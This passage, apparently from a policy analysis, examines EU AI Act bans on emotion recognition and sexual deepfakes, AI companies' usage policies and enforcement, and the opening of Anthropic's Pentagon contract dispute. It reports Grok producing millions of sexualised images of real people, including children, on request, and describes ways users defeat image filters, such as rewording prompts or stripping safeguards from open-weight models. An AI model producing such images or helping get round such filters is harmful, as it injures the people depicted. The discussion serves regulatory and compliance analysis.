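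Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions*. They argue that the review mostly tested an old theory in which six basic emotions each have a typical face, and that this theory's failure is weak evidence about how much expressions can reveal. They think people express dozens of emotions through the face, voice and body together, and that large statistical models could learn to tell them apart. This is a fair criticism of the six-emotion theory, which many commercial products have used. It is less helpful to an employer because part of the evidence concerns what observers perceive, and observers may agree that a clerk sounds annoyed when the clerk only has a cold.

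Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from Denmark's digital government agency, goes further than the review and tells businesses that AI cannot reliably infer emotions from data. If unreliability were the only reason for the ban, an accuracy requirement would make more sense. Legislators could demand proof that a product works, with the strictest standards where mistakes do the most harm. Instead, Article 5(1)(f) bans using a tool on a supermarket's cashiers but not on its customers, although the tool is no better at reading customers. It also makes an exception for safety, where a wrong answer could get somebody hurt.

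Unequal power explains the pattern much better, and that argument doesn't weaken as the technology improves. A perfectly accurate monitor would be worse for the cashiers in one respect, since they could no longer hide their irritation with a manager. The ban at work and in education can therefore be justified even if Cowen and colleagues are right.

The scientific objection matters more for the uses that Article 5 leaves lawful, especially the lie detector. If 10 in every 1,000 travellers lie, and the machine classifies 90% of liars and 90% of honest people correctly, it will flag 9 liars and 99 honest travellers, so 11 out of 12 people it flags will have told the truth. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply here, but testing is hard because nobody has a sure way of knowing what a person felt. Suppliers can get good scores by testing on actors with exaggerated expressions.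 A useful accuracy requirement would have to specify realistic tests and count false alarms.

### What regulators have done

Data protection authorities dealt with emotion recognition before the AI Act applied. In 2022 Hungary's authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls, and ordered the bank to stop. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority stressed the vulnerable position of employees, much as the AI Act later did. But the decision also protected the bank's customers, whom Article 5(1)(f) does not cover, and it did not depend on classifying voices as biometric data.

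In May 2026 Italy's authority issued a formal warning to Myndoor, a start-up near Milan whose plug-in for Slack and Microsoft Teams infers employees' stress from their chat messages. According to PPC Land (2026), the warning concerned the transmission of aggregated stress reports, and the authority cited both data protection law and the AI Act but imposed no fine. If the authority had point (f) in mind, it reads the ban more widely than the Commission, which excludes text from it. Aggregation is a weak defence in a small team, where a manager can easily guess whose messages raised the average.

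In Denmark, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen supervises the ban on emotion recognition, along with the bans on manipulation, exploitation, social scoring and face scraping. In September it announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited practices. Inspections suit the emotion recognition ban better than waiting for complaints, because an inspector can ask to see what appears on a call centre supervisor's screen.

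## The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

The original AI Act did not ban tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. Legislators added a ban in 2026, a few months after users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images on the social network X. The ban has applied since 2 December.

### The Grok episode

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter a photograph of a real person with a short text prompt, and many asked it to undress the person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days around New Year, and judged 65% of them to be sexualised. That implies a total of 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized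 images*. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

Not all of these were deepfakes of unwilling people. The Center's count included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photographs, the prompts or whether anyone had consented. The figure for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, there would still be 300,000 such images in 11 days.

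xAI's acceptable use policy already forbade users to depict real people in a pornographic manner or to sexualise children. A user could argue that a stranger edited into a bikini was not pornography, and the policy did little good while xAI's own product made the pictures on request. X's early response was aimed at users. It warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

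X then limited the image feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January, which made offenders easier to trace but did not stop them, and restricted it further on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly still generated undressed images of people after that. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform.

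Regulators used laws on online platforms. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January that could lead to a fine of 10% of worldwide revenue, and was still issuing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

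### Whether Europe needed a new law

Before the ban, no single EU law specifically prohibited these tools. Euronews quotes Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, on "a big lack of legal certainty". Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that laws such as the Digital Services Act mainly deal with how platforms spread the images, and supported a ban on creating them. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries to make it a crime to share manipulated intimate images, but they have until June 2027 to comply. That crime applies to the person who shares the image, not the company that sells the tool.

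Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it has. The case for enforcing existing rules is strong for Grok on X, because a very large platform was publishing the pictures itself, and the Digital Services Act already covered that. The case is weaker for a small website that digitally undresses the person in a photograph and sends the result privately to one customer, because no very large platform is involved and the picture may never be published. The new ban adds most in such cases, although Grok made it politically urgent.

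### How the text changed

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it, did not include the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban on 13 March 2026, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The Parliament then adopted its own version by 569 votes to 45 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Negotiators agreed on a common text in May.

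The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a working table from the negotiations, sets the versions side by side. The most important differences were these:

| Point | Parliament | Council | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that alter or generate realistic images or videos | Those "capable of" generating, manipulating or reproducing images, video or audio | Those that generate or manipulate images, video or audio |
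| Child sexual abuse material | No separate ban | Banned | Banned |
| Consent | "consent" | "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" | Same as the Council's |
| Safeguards that protect a provider | "effective" | "effective" | "reasonable and adequate" |
| Use | Banned, unless the user has effective safeguards | Banned for any system that counts as "capable" | Banned only if the purpose is to make the forbidden material |
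| Art and satire | Freedom of expression and the arts, in the preamble only | A separate paragraph protects both | Non-realistic art, in the preamble only |

The Council defined "capable of" to cover only systems built to produce the prohibited content and systems without effective safeguards. Its text therefore would not have banned nearly every image model, even though most could produce a nude, and the final wording is a smaller change than it seems. The change to the rule on use matters more because the Council's text, read literally, would have banned a designer from using a poorly protected model even to draw a landscape.

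Replacing "effective" with "reasonable and adequate" helps providers. A filter that users defeat every day is not effective, but its provider could argue that it was reasonable if nobody in the industry had a better one.

### What the ban covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted two points into Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material.

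The preamble applies the word **"realistic"** to the person's face, voice or body, which must appear in a credible, real-life manner. The setting need not be believable, so a lifelike nude of a neighbour on the moon counts. Nor must the body match the neighbour's real one, which the software can only approximate. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies do not count.

The new provisions do not define "identifiable". A clear face is enough, but it is less certain whether the term covers a picture showing only a tattoo that the victim's friends would recognise, or a generic body captioned with the victim's name. EU data protection law treats people as identifiable even if somebody has to combine several clues, and a court would probably take the same approach.

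The intimate parts listed in the preamble are the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The preamble expressly excludes partial nudity that does not reveal these parts. Point (ba) therefore does not cover a picture of a woman whom Grok has put in a bikini, unless it shows sexually explicit activity. The ban would still allow many of the images that led to it.

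The person depicted must consent to "that generation or manipulation", so posting a holiday photograph or having posed nude for a photographer does not count as consent.

Paragraph 1b adds that editing does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity. The preamble's examples are adjusting the brightness, changing the background and adding a text heading. This exemption protects ordinary photo editors, but it would also cover someone who takes a leaked nude, changes the background to the woman's office and adds her name.

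Face-swapping is a harder case. If software puts an actress's face on a performer in a pornographic film, the result shows no more skin than the original, so a seller of the software might rely on paragraph 1b. The better reading is that the software has generated new material of the actress, who was not in the original. The preamble supports this reading because it includes the face among the criteria for realism, but paragraph 1b would be clearer if it measured exposure separately for each person.

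Point (bb) has no consent exception and applies even to entirely synthetic material. It allows for defences in national law, which according to the preamble include police investigations and testing whether a system complies with the ban. A testing company still needs to check that its country's law contains such a defence. Point (ba) has no equivalent for testing, so testers would be safest using photographs of volunteers who have agreed to this use.

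### When a general-purpose model breaks the ban

Under paragraph 1a, a provider breaks the ban if making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse. A general-purpose image model therefore complies with the ban if its safeguards are good enough, even if they sometimes fail.

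It is unclear how often safeguards may fail. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users made 3 million attempts, a filter that stopped 99.9% of them would still let through 3,000 pictures. A regulator could consider that filter reliable, or could find it inadequate because of the number of victims.

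Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. Private users are not deployers, so the ban does not cover a man who uses AI at home to turn a photograph of a former girlfriend into a nude image. Most of the people who typed requests to Grok were also private users. Such users can be held liable only under criminal law or through a civil claim.

The four cases below assume that the user is a business or a professional:

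| Case | The tool's provider | The user |
|---|---|---|
| An app that undresses people in photographs | Breaks the ban, unless it reliably obtains their consent | Breaks the ban without that consent |
| A general model that a user tricks into undressing a colleague | Complies if its safeguards were adequate and it corrects the weakness | Breaks the ban |
| A film studio that generates a sex scene with an adult performer who has agreed to it | Complies, with the same conditions on safeguards | Complies |
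| A drawn cartoon of a naked politician | Complies | Complies |

A "nudify" app cannot rely on users ticking a box to promise they have permission, because the consent has to come from the person in the picture. An app that worked only on photographs of its verified user might be legal.

In the second case, the provider's responsibility depends largely on how the user got past the filter. If the user called the picture an anatomy study, the provider should have foreseen this, and the preamble expects providers to plan for foreseeable ways around their safeguards. One success doesn't prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but the provider would have trouble defending itself if the same wording still worked a month after a victim reported it. A user who retrained the model on pornography has probably made a significant technical modification, for which the original provider is not responsible.

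The performer's consent has to be specific. A contract that allows "any scene, for any production" is probably not specific enough, and consent to one scene does not cover a more explicit version the studio generates later. People can also withdraw consent under data protection law, which would presumably stop new scenes, but the regulation does not settle what happens to finished ones.

A cartoon of a politician naked on a throne is legal because it is not realistic. A photorealistic version would break the ban, even if it were obviously a joke.

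### How a provider could show compliance

The Council's draft preamble suggested checking consent by authenticating users' accounts and controlling which images they could upload. The final version calls only for appropriate means of reliably collecting and demonstrating consent, and only for systems intended to make intimate material. A provider might have the person in the photograph record a short live video agreeing to a described picture, compare the faces in the video and the photograph, and keep a record. This would stop most people from using a stranger's photograph. It would not detect whether a partner had pressured the person into recording the video, and it would mean storing sensitive data that could be a target for theft.

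Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted to require a consent request whenever a system depicts a real person. That would also have protected women shown in bikinis, but a newspaper cartoonist using AI would have had to ask a minister's permission for a fully clothed caricature.

For general-purpose systems, the preamble lists optional measures such as removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. To show that its measures were adequate, a provider could test many known ways of bypassing them on volunteers' photographs before release, publish how many succeeded, repeat the test after each update, and record how quickly it dealt with complaints.

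A classifier that detects nudity in an image cannot determine whether the person shown consented. The easiest solution is to refuse every realistic nude based on a photograph of a real person, but this would also block consenting performers and surgeons who want to show patients the likely result of breast reconstruction. The regulation permits both uses but does not require providers to offer them, and because Article 5's fines are so high, many providers will probably block more than the law requires.

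### Satire, art and open-weight models

The final text dropped the Council's paragraph on art and satire, but the loss is smaller than it looks. That paragraph protected only satire that did not realistically show identifiable people's intimate parts or sexual activity, and the final ban does not cover such works anyway. According to the preamble, the ban is a justified limit on free expression because it covers only realistic depictions made without consent. This is persuasive for most satire, since a drawing can mock a president as well as a fake photograph can. Artists whose subject is deepfakes have a stronger objection, because their work may need to be realistic.

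Developers of open-weight models object that they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The preamble allows for this by making the assessment of corrective measures depend on how a system was released, and it explicitly mentions open-source releases. These developers must still take reasonable precautions before release, such as cleaning the training data.

The risk is that developers choose open release because it lightens their duties. A filter hardly seems adequate if a user can download the model and switch it off by deleting one line of code, and deleting a line hardly seems a "significant technical modification". Adding a small file that someone else has trained on pornography is harder to classify, because it takes only minutes but changes what the model can do. A developer might also argue that it released only a model, whereas Article 5 bans AI systems. Responsibility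 would then fall on whoever built the model into an app.

### The first days

On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Most of the leading sites therefore did not withdraw voluntarily, even though the law was published in July, which gave them more than four months' notice. It is too early to blame regulators for the sites' continued availability.

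There is little official guidance on the ban. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, directs readers to documents on the AI Act's separate duty to label AI-generated content, including guidelines, a code of practice, answers to common questions and three technical studies, but can recommend only the regulation's preamble for the deepfake ban. Providers most need to know what failure rate is acceptable, what counts as a significant technical modification, and what record would prove consent.

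The Commission supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, as well as systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it would be responsible for Grok both on X and as a separate app. National authorities supervise small nudification sites that run on someone else's model.

Fines may not deter the operator of such a site. Jarovsky notes that the maximum fine for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover, so a site with an annual turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. National authorities can also order a product off the EU market. That would hurt the operator more than a fine, but an operator outside Europe may ignore the order.

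## How AI companies write and revise their usage policies

A usage policy applies to more people than any government list of prohibited uses, because everyone who uses a chatbot has to follow one. The company that writes the policy also interprets it, enforces it and decides when to change it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have taken noticeably different approaches.

Anthropic's policy is the longest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, puts the version that took effect on 12 November at 17 pages. It has 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to everyone, followed by conditions for high-risk uses and extra rules for products such as public chatbots. OpenAI's policy, last revised on 20 November, groups short bans under five headings. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) fits on a page. Meta attaches its list to the licence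 for its open-weight Llama models.

| Company | Weapons | Surveillance | Who can get an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans designing, making or testing weapons, and software for operating them, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Bans tracking "a person or their property without that person's consent", live or from old data | "certain governmental customers", by contract |
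| OpenAI | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Bans live biometric identification in public, and monitoring people's private information without authorisation | "specific partners", case by case |
| Google | No separate clause; bans content that facilitates violence or illegal acts | Bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | Anyone, if Google finds that public benefits outweigh the harm |
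| Meta (Llama) | Bans military and warfare uses | Bans collecting or inferring sensitive personal information without a legal right to it | US national security agencies, their contractors and some allies |

Anthropic's weapons section reaches furthest into ordinary engineering because it covers components and code as well as finished weapons. The company has found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report in The Verge. An arms manufacturer can still use Claude for its payroll, because the policy restricts uses and does not exclude any industry. If the same manufacturer wanted Google's Gemini to write fire-control code, it would have to decide whether that "facilitates" violence, and Google's policy does not define "facilitates".

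The surveillance clauses can forbid too much. Suppose a volunteer mountain rescue team wants a model to search drone footage for a missing walker. Anthropic's clause bans tracking people's location without their consent, which an unconscious walker can't give. The clause has exceptions for purposes such as journalism and content moderation, but not for rescue, and a volunteer team can't negotiate its own terms as a government customer could. Google's ban also seems to cover the search, though Google could easily allow it for its public benefit. OpenAI's policy probably permits it if the software looks for any human shape and does not try to recognise the walker's face. Anthropic is very unlikely to close a rescue team's account, but the team would be relying on the company's good sense rather than the policy's wording.

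### Conditions and customers' customers

For some uses, the companies set conditions instead of a ban. Anthropic lists 11 areas, including credit, housing, medicine and immigration status, in which a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. An insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full without review, but a qualified person must review any decision to refuse a claim or pay only part of it. An immigration official who approves 200 recommendations in a day would have trouble meeting the "meaningfully review" standard, but Anthropic cannot watch the official at work.

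When Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, such as a warehouse robot, a qualified person must be able to observe and stop it at any time. Limits on speed or force must come from the machine itself or from a separate controller. Unusually, this rule would still protect people if the model malfunctioned or somebody tricked it.

OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes automation in a similar set of areas. Its October 2025 policy applied this rule to automated "decisions", while the current one applies it to "actions", including transactions and submissions. The new wording fits software agents, which may file a form or move money without anyone calling that a decision. Google asks for "human supervision" of automated decisions that harm people's rights but does not say what the supervisor must do.

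Many people use AI models through another company's product. Anthropic counts them as users bound by its policy, but a passenger using an airline's chatbot has probably never heard of the policy and has no Anthropic account to lose, so the pressure to comply falls on the airline. Terms that Anthropic offers through the reseller Carahsoft require customers and their users to follow the policy, and require customers to answer reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* likewise forbid customers from letting their end users use Co-Scientist, a research tool, to cheat academically. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for apps that only use a model to run a feature.

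### The main revisions

OpenAI used to rely much more on prior approval. Its changelog has 14 entries going back to February 2021, and two record the end of that system. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval of their applications, and in November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It said it would instead monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. Some such change was probably unavoidable, because nobody could have reviewed every application built on these models since then, but it meant that OpenAI would usually learn of a bad use after it had begun.

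On 10 January 2024 OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept its ban on developing or using weapons. The company told reporters it wanted to allow national security work that fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That is a sensible reason to narrow the ban, which had covered even a military hospital's paperwork. But the changelog says only that the update made the policies clearer and added guidance for particular services, so someone relying on it would not learn that the ban had been removed.

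In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of Llama for American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. It argued that this would help the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI. The ban still applied to other licensees.

In February 2025, Google's executives dropped a promise about the company's own conduct, citing global competition in AI and the need for democracies to lead. Google had pledged in its 2018 AI Principles not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The rules for Google's customers did not change then, and have not changed since 17 December 2024. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the update to its customer rules as introducing no new policies, although the update added exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses.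 These exceptions permit some uses that were previously forbidden, so the update did change the policy, though probably harmlessly.

Anthropic has loosened some rules and tightened others. In 2024, *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to uncover sabotage campaigns or human trafficking. Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. The September 2025 version still barred targeting individual voters using personal data, but the current one doesn't. OpenAI still bans political campaigning and lobbying, so a campaign consultant can now do work with Claude that OpenAI forbids with ChatGPT.

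The conditions for high-risk uses have also changed. According to Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy update*, they applied only when consumers saw the model's output, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 text covers anyone who uses Claude to help make decisions about a person, so an employer that screens job applicants internally with Claude now needs a qualified reviewer. Automatically generated news is no longer on the high-risk list.

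Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of its changes as clarifications, prompted by Claude working independently for longer and by new patterns of misuse. State media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fake news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and has now gathered those rules into one section. The new section also bans planting misleading material where search engines and AI systems will draw on it for answers. The update also forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models, a rule the company enforces mainly by ending the conversation.

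### What OpenAI will approve for governments

OpenAI's November revision requires the company's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement use. It also incorporates a separate document, OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, under which the company will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight.

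The principles are far more permissive about weapons than the public policy. They do not rule out offensive military operations or help with targeting, though targeting systems are subject to "heightened scrutiny". People must make informed decisions about the conditions for attacks, including the type of target and the area and length of time in which the system may operate, but they do not have to approve each attack. The Navy's hypothetical patrol boat could meet this test if officers had chosen which class of ship it may attack, in which strait and for how many days. The test resembles the Pentagon's own standard and also uses the phrase "appropriate levels", but it is more specific about what people must decide in advance.

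OpenAI opposes domestic surveillance that involves "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". An agency could argue that a bulk programme is neither unauthorized nor unconstrained if it has legal authority and some limits. OpenAI's principles also rule out retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights. This clause is narrower than the corresponding one in the 2024 Framework, which covered tracking even when no punishment followed, but it avoids the Framework's troublesome "solely". Noncitizens living in the country have the same protection as citizens, but the surveillance clause does not protect foreigners abroad.

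OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into something like case law. In the document, it promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, but not to publish them. Outsiders may therefore learn as little from them as from the Pentagon's unpublished weapon reviews.

### From a forbidden request to a closed account

AI companies enforce their rules in stages. They train their models to refuse some requests, and classifiers may block others as they arrive. Automated systems also look for suspicious patterns across a user's activity, and staff can review what they flag. The company may then warn the user or limit, suspend or close the account, and the user can appeal.

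Anthropic now states explicitly in its policy that a blocked request does not necessarily count against the user, which should reassure a biologist whose harmless question triggers a filter. Users who often encounter such blocks in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards.

The companies need different amounts of evidence before they act against a user. Google's process is fairly cautious. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google notifies users once it has confirmed a violation and may restrict them after repeated ones. The restriction can extend to the whole Google account, which for many people includes their email and photos. Anthropic needs less evidence. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) allowed action if the company "discover[ed]" a violation, the 2025 version if it learned of one, and the current version if it suspects one.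 Acting on suspicion makes sense when most of the evidence is on the customer's own computers, but more innocent customers will lose access, and a business that has built its product on Claude could lose a great deal before anyone hears its appeal.

An influence campaign shows why blocking individual requests isn't enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website carried copied academic work under false attributions, and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. The operators tried to hide that they were Russian.

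A request for a social media post about national sovereignty breaks no rule. Students and think tanks might make the same request, so OpenAI would have no good reason to train a model to refuse it or a classifier to block it. The concealment broke OpenAI's ban on deceit, and investigators could establish it only by comparing accounts and looking at material outside ChatGPT. They began with AI-generated posts, which led them to the website and the index. OpenAI then banned the accounts and published its findings. It could not take down the website, and the operators could try to return under new names or switch to an open-weight model. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences, so the ban probably prevented little immediate harm. Publishing the details may have been more useful, because other platforms could then look for the same operation.

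AI companies sometimes report violations to law enforcement. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). After trained staff review an automated flag, the company refers the case if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. In one case, OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, the investigators lacked context they needed, since a violent message may read quite differently if it answers a question about the plot of a novel.

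### What the published figures reveal

Anthropic (2025) reported that it banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. For the first half of 2025, it reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* quotes figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for the second half of 2025.

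About 4% of appeals succeeded in late 2024 and 3% a year later. The low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that reviewers rarely overrule the first decision. The rate doesn't cover the great majority of banned users, who never appealed, some of whom were presumably spammers with no interest in appealing. Anthropic's totals also include bans for using Claude from unsupported countries and for breaking its general terms, without separating them from bans for weapons work or surveillance.

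A count of bans doesn't show how common misuse is either. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) tries to measure this directly for elections. From 250,000 conversations in a single week, the company estimated that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting and 0.002% broke its election rules. The second figure represents at most five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. The sample came from Anthropic's consumer app, but someone running hundreds of fake accounts would more likely connect software to the model directly. A deceptive campaign can also consist entirely of conversations that look innocent, as with the Burke Institute. The result is good evidence that ordinary users seldom ask for help with election fraud, but weak evidence about organised campaigns.

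### Whether the companies are bound by their own rules

Critics can point out that a company can drop any of these prohibitions when it becomes inconvenient. The record partly supports this, because OpenAI, Meta and Google all relaxed their positions on military work within about 13 months. The companies reply that both the technology and its misuse change quickly. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and the attempts to write weapon-control software with Claude are a fair example of a misuse worth promptly adding to the prohibitions.

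Not every revision has loosened the rules. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance, which annoyed the Trump administration. The limits in Anthropic's next revision explicitly covered already collected data and work to improve surveillance tools. A company can evidently keep a rule that loses it customers, but its reasons for doing so are its own values, reputation and staff, and outsiders cannot enforce any of these.

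Advance notice of policy changes offers a little protection. Anthropic published its latest rewrite 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice. OpenAI customers with negotiated agreements have more protection, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that permissions in existing agreements continue. Those agreements protect a large customer if OpenAI tightens its rules, but people whom a customer might track or target have no agreement with OpenAI and so no similar protection if OpenAI loosens its rules.

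Secrecy about enforcement is the more serious problem, because a company can keep a rule in its policy without enforcing it. The figures companies have released since Klyman's 2024 survey fill only part of the gap in disclosure it found. OpenAI published a count of police referrals but not the number of false alarms, the countries involved or any earlier figure for comparison. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but will choose the contents itself.

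The companies also publish case studies. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse in seven areas, including surveillance and conventional weapons, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Such reports show that companies enforce their policies, but they include only the misuse a company noticed, so they cannot show how much it missed.

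Outsiders could estimate how often a ban fails by testing the safeguards themselves, but the policies restrict such testing. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits attempts to get round its safeguards without prior authorisation. Researchers therefore need permission from the company whose ban they want to test. The companies have a reason to require it, since a tester's prompts may at first look exactly like an attacker's.

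Public pressure sometimes makes companies more open. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic agreed in June to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request because of national security concerns. The law can also compel some disclosure. European rules require Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which describes the company's detection systems and its channels for user complaints.

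Neither kind of pressure works well on government contracts. When OpenAI announced limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its Pentagon agreement, The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, which is hard to check without the full contracts. A better answer is the programme described in OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, which aims to give public oversight bodies the tools and expertise to examine how agencies use AI. If the agencies allow it, legislators and inspectors can see secret material that journalists can't.

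No public register shows which agencies have exceptions to these policies or what each exception permits. This matters because the customers most able to use AI for weapons and mass surveillance are also the most likely to have their own terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Claude as "extensively deployed" across the Pentagon and other national security agencies. Negotiated terms at these agencies can replace parts of the policy that everyone else has to follow.

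## Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove the last two prohibitions from its terms with Anthropic, and blacklisted the company when it refused. The dispute tested whether a supplier can hold a government to a prohibited-use list by contract. Two lawsuits followed. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of them, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

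### The terms before the dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

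The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Judge Lin describes these prohibitions as "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to track a million Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor.

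The Pentagon could therefore have broken either prohibition with little risk of discovery, yet it still wanted them removed, most likely because the terms affected people who intended to obey them. A government lawyer who reviews a new project has to read the contract, and a contractor that builds on Claude has its own agreement to comply with.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

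Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon made this a general policy. His AI strategy memo, issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Such terms remove the supplier's list of prohibited uses, leaving only the law and any internal policies that the Pentagon chooses to keep as limits.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two prohibitions. From 4 December to 4 March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

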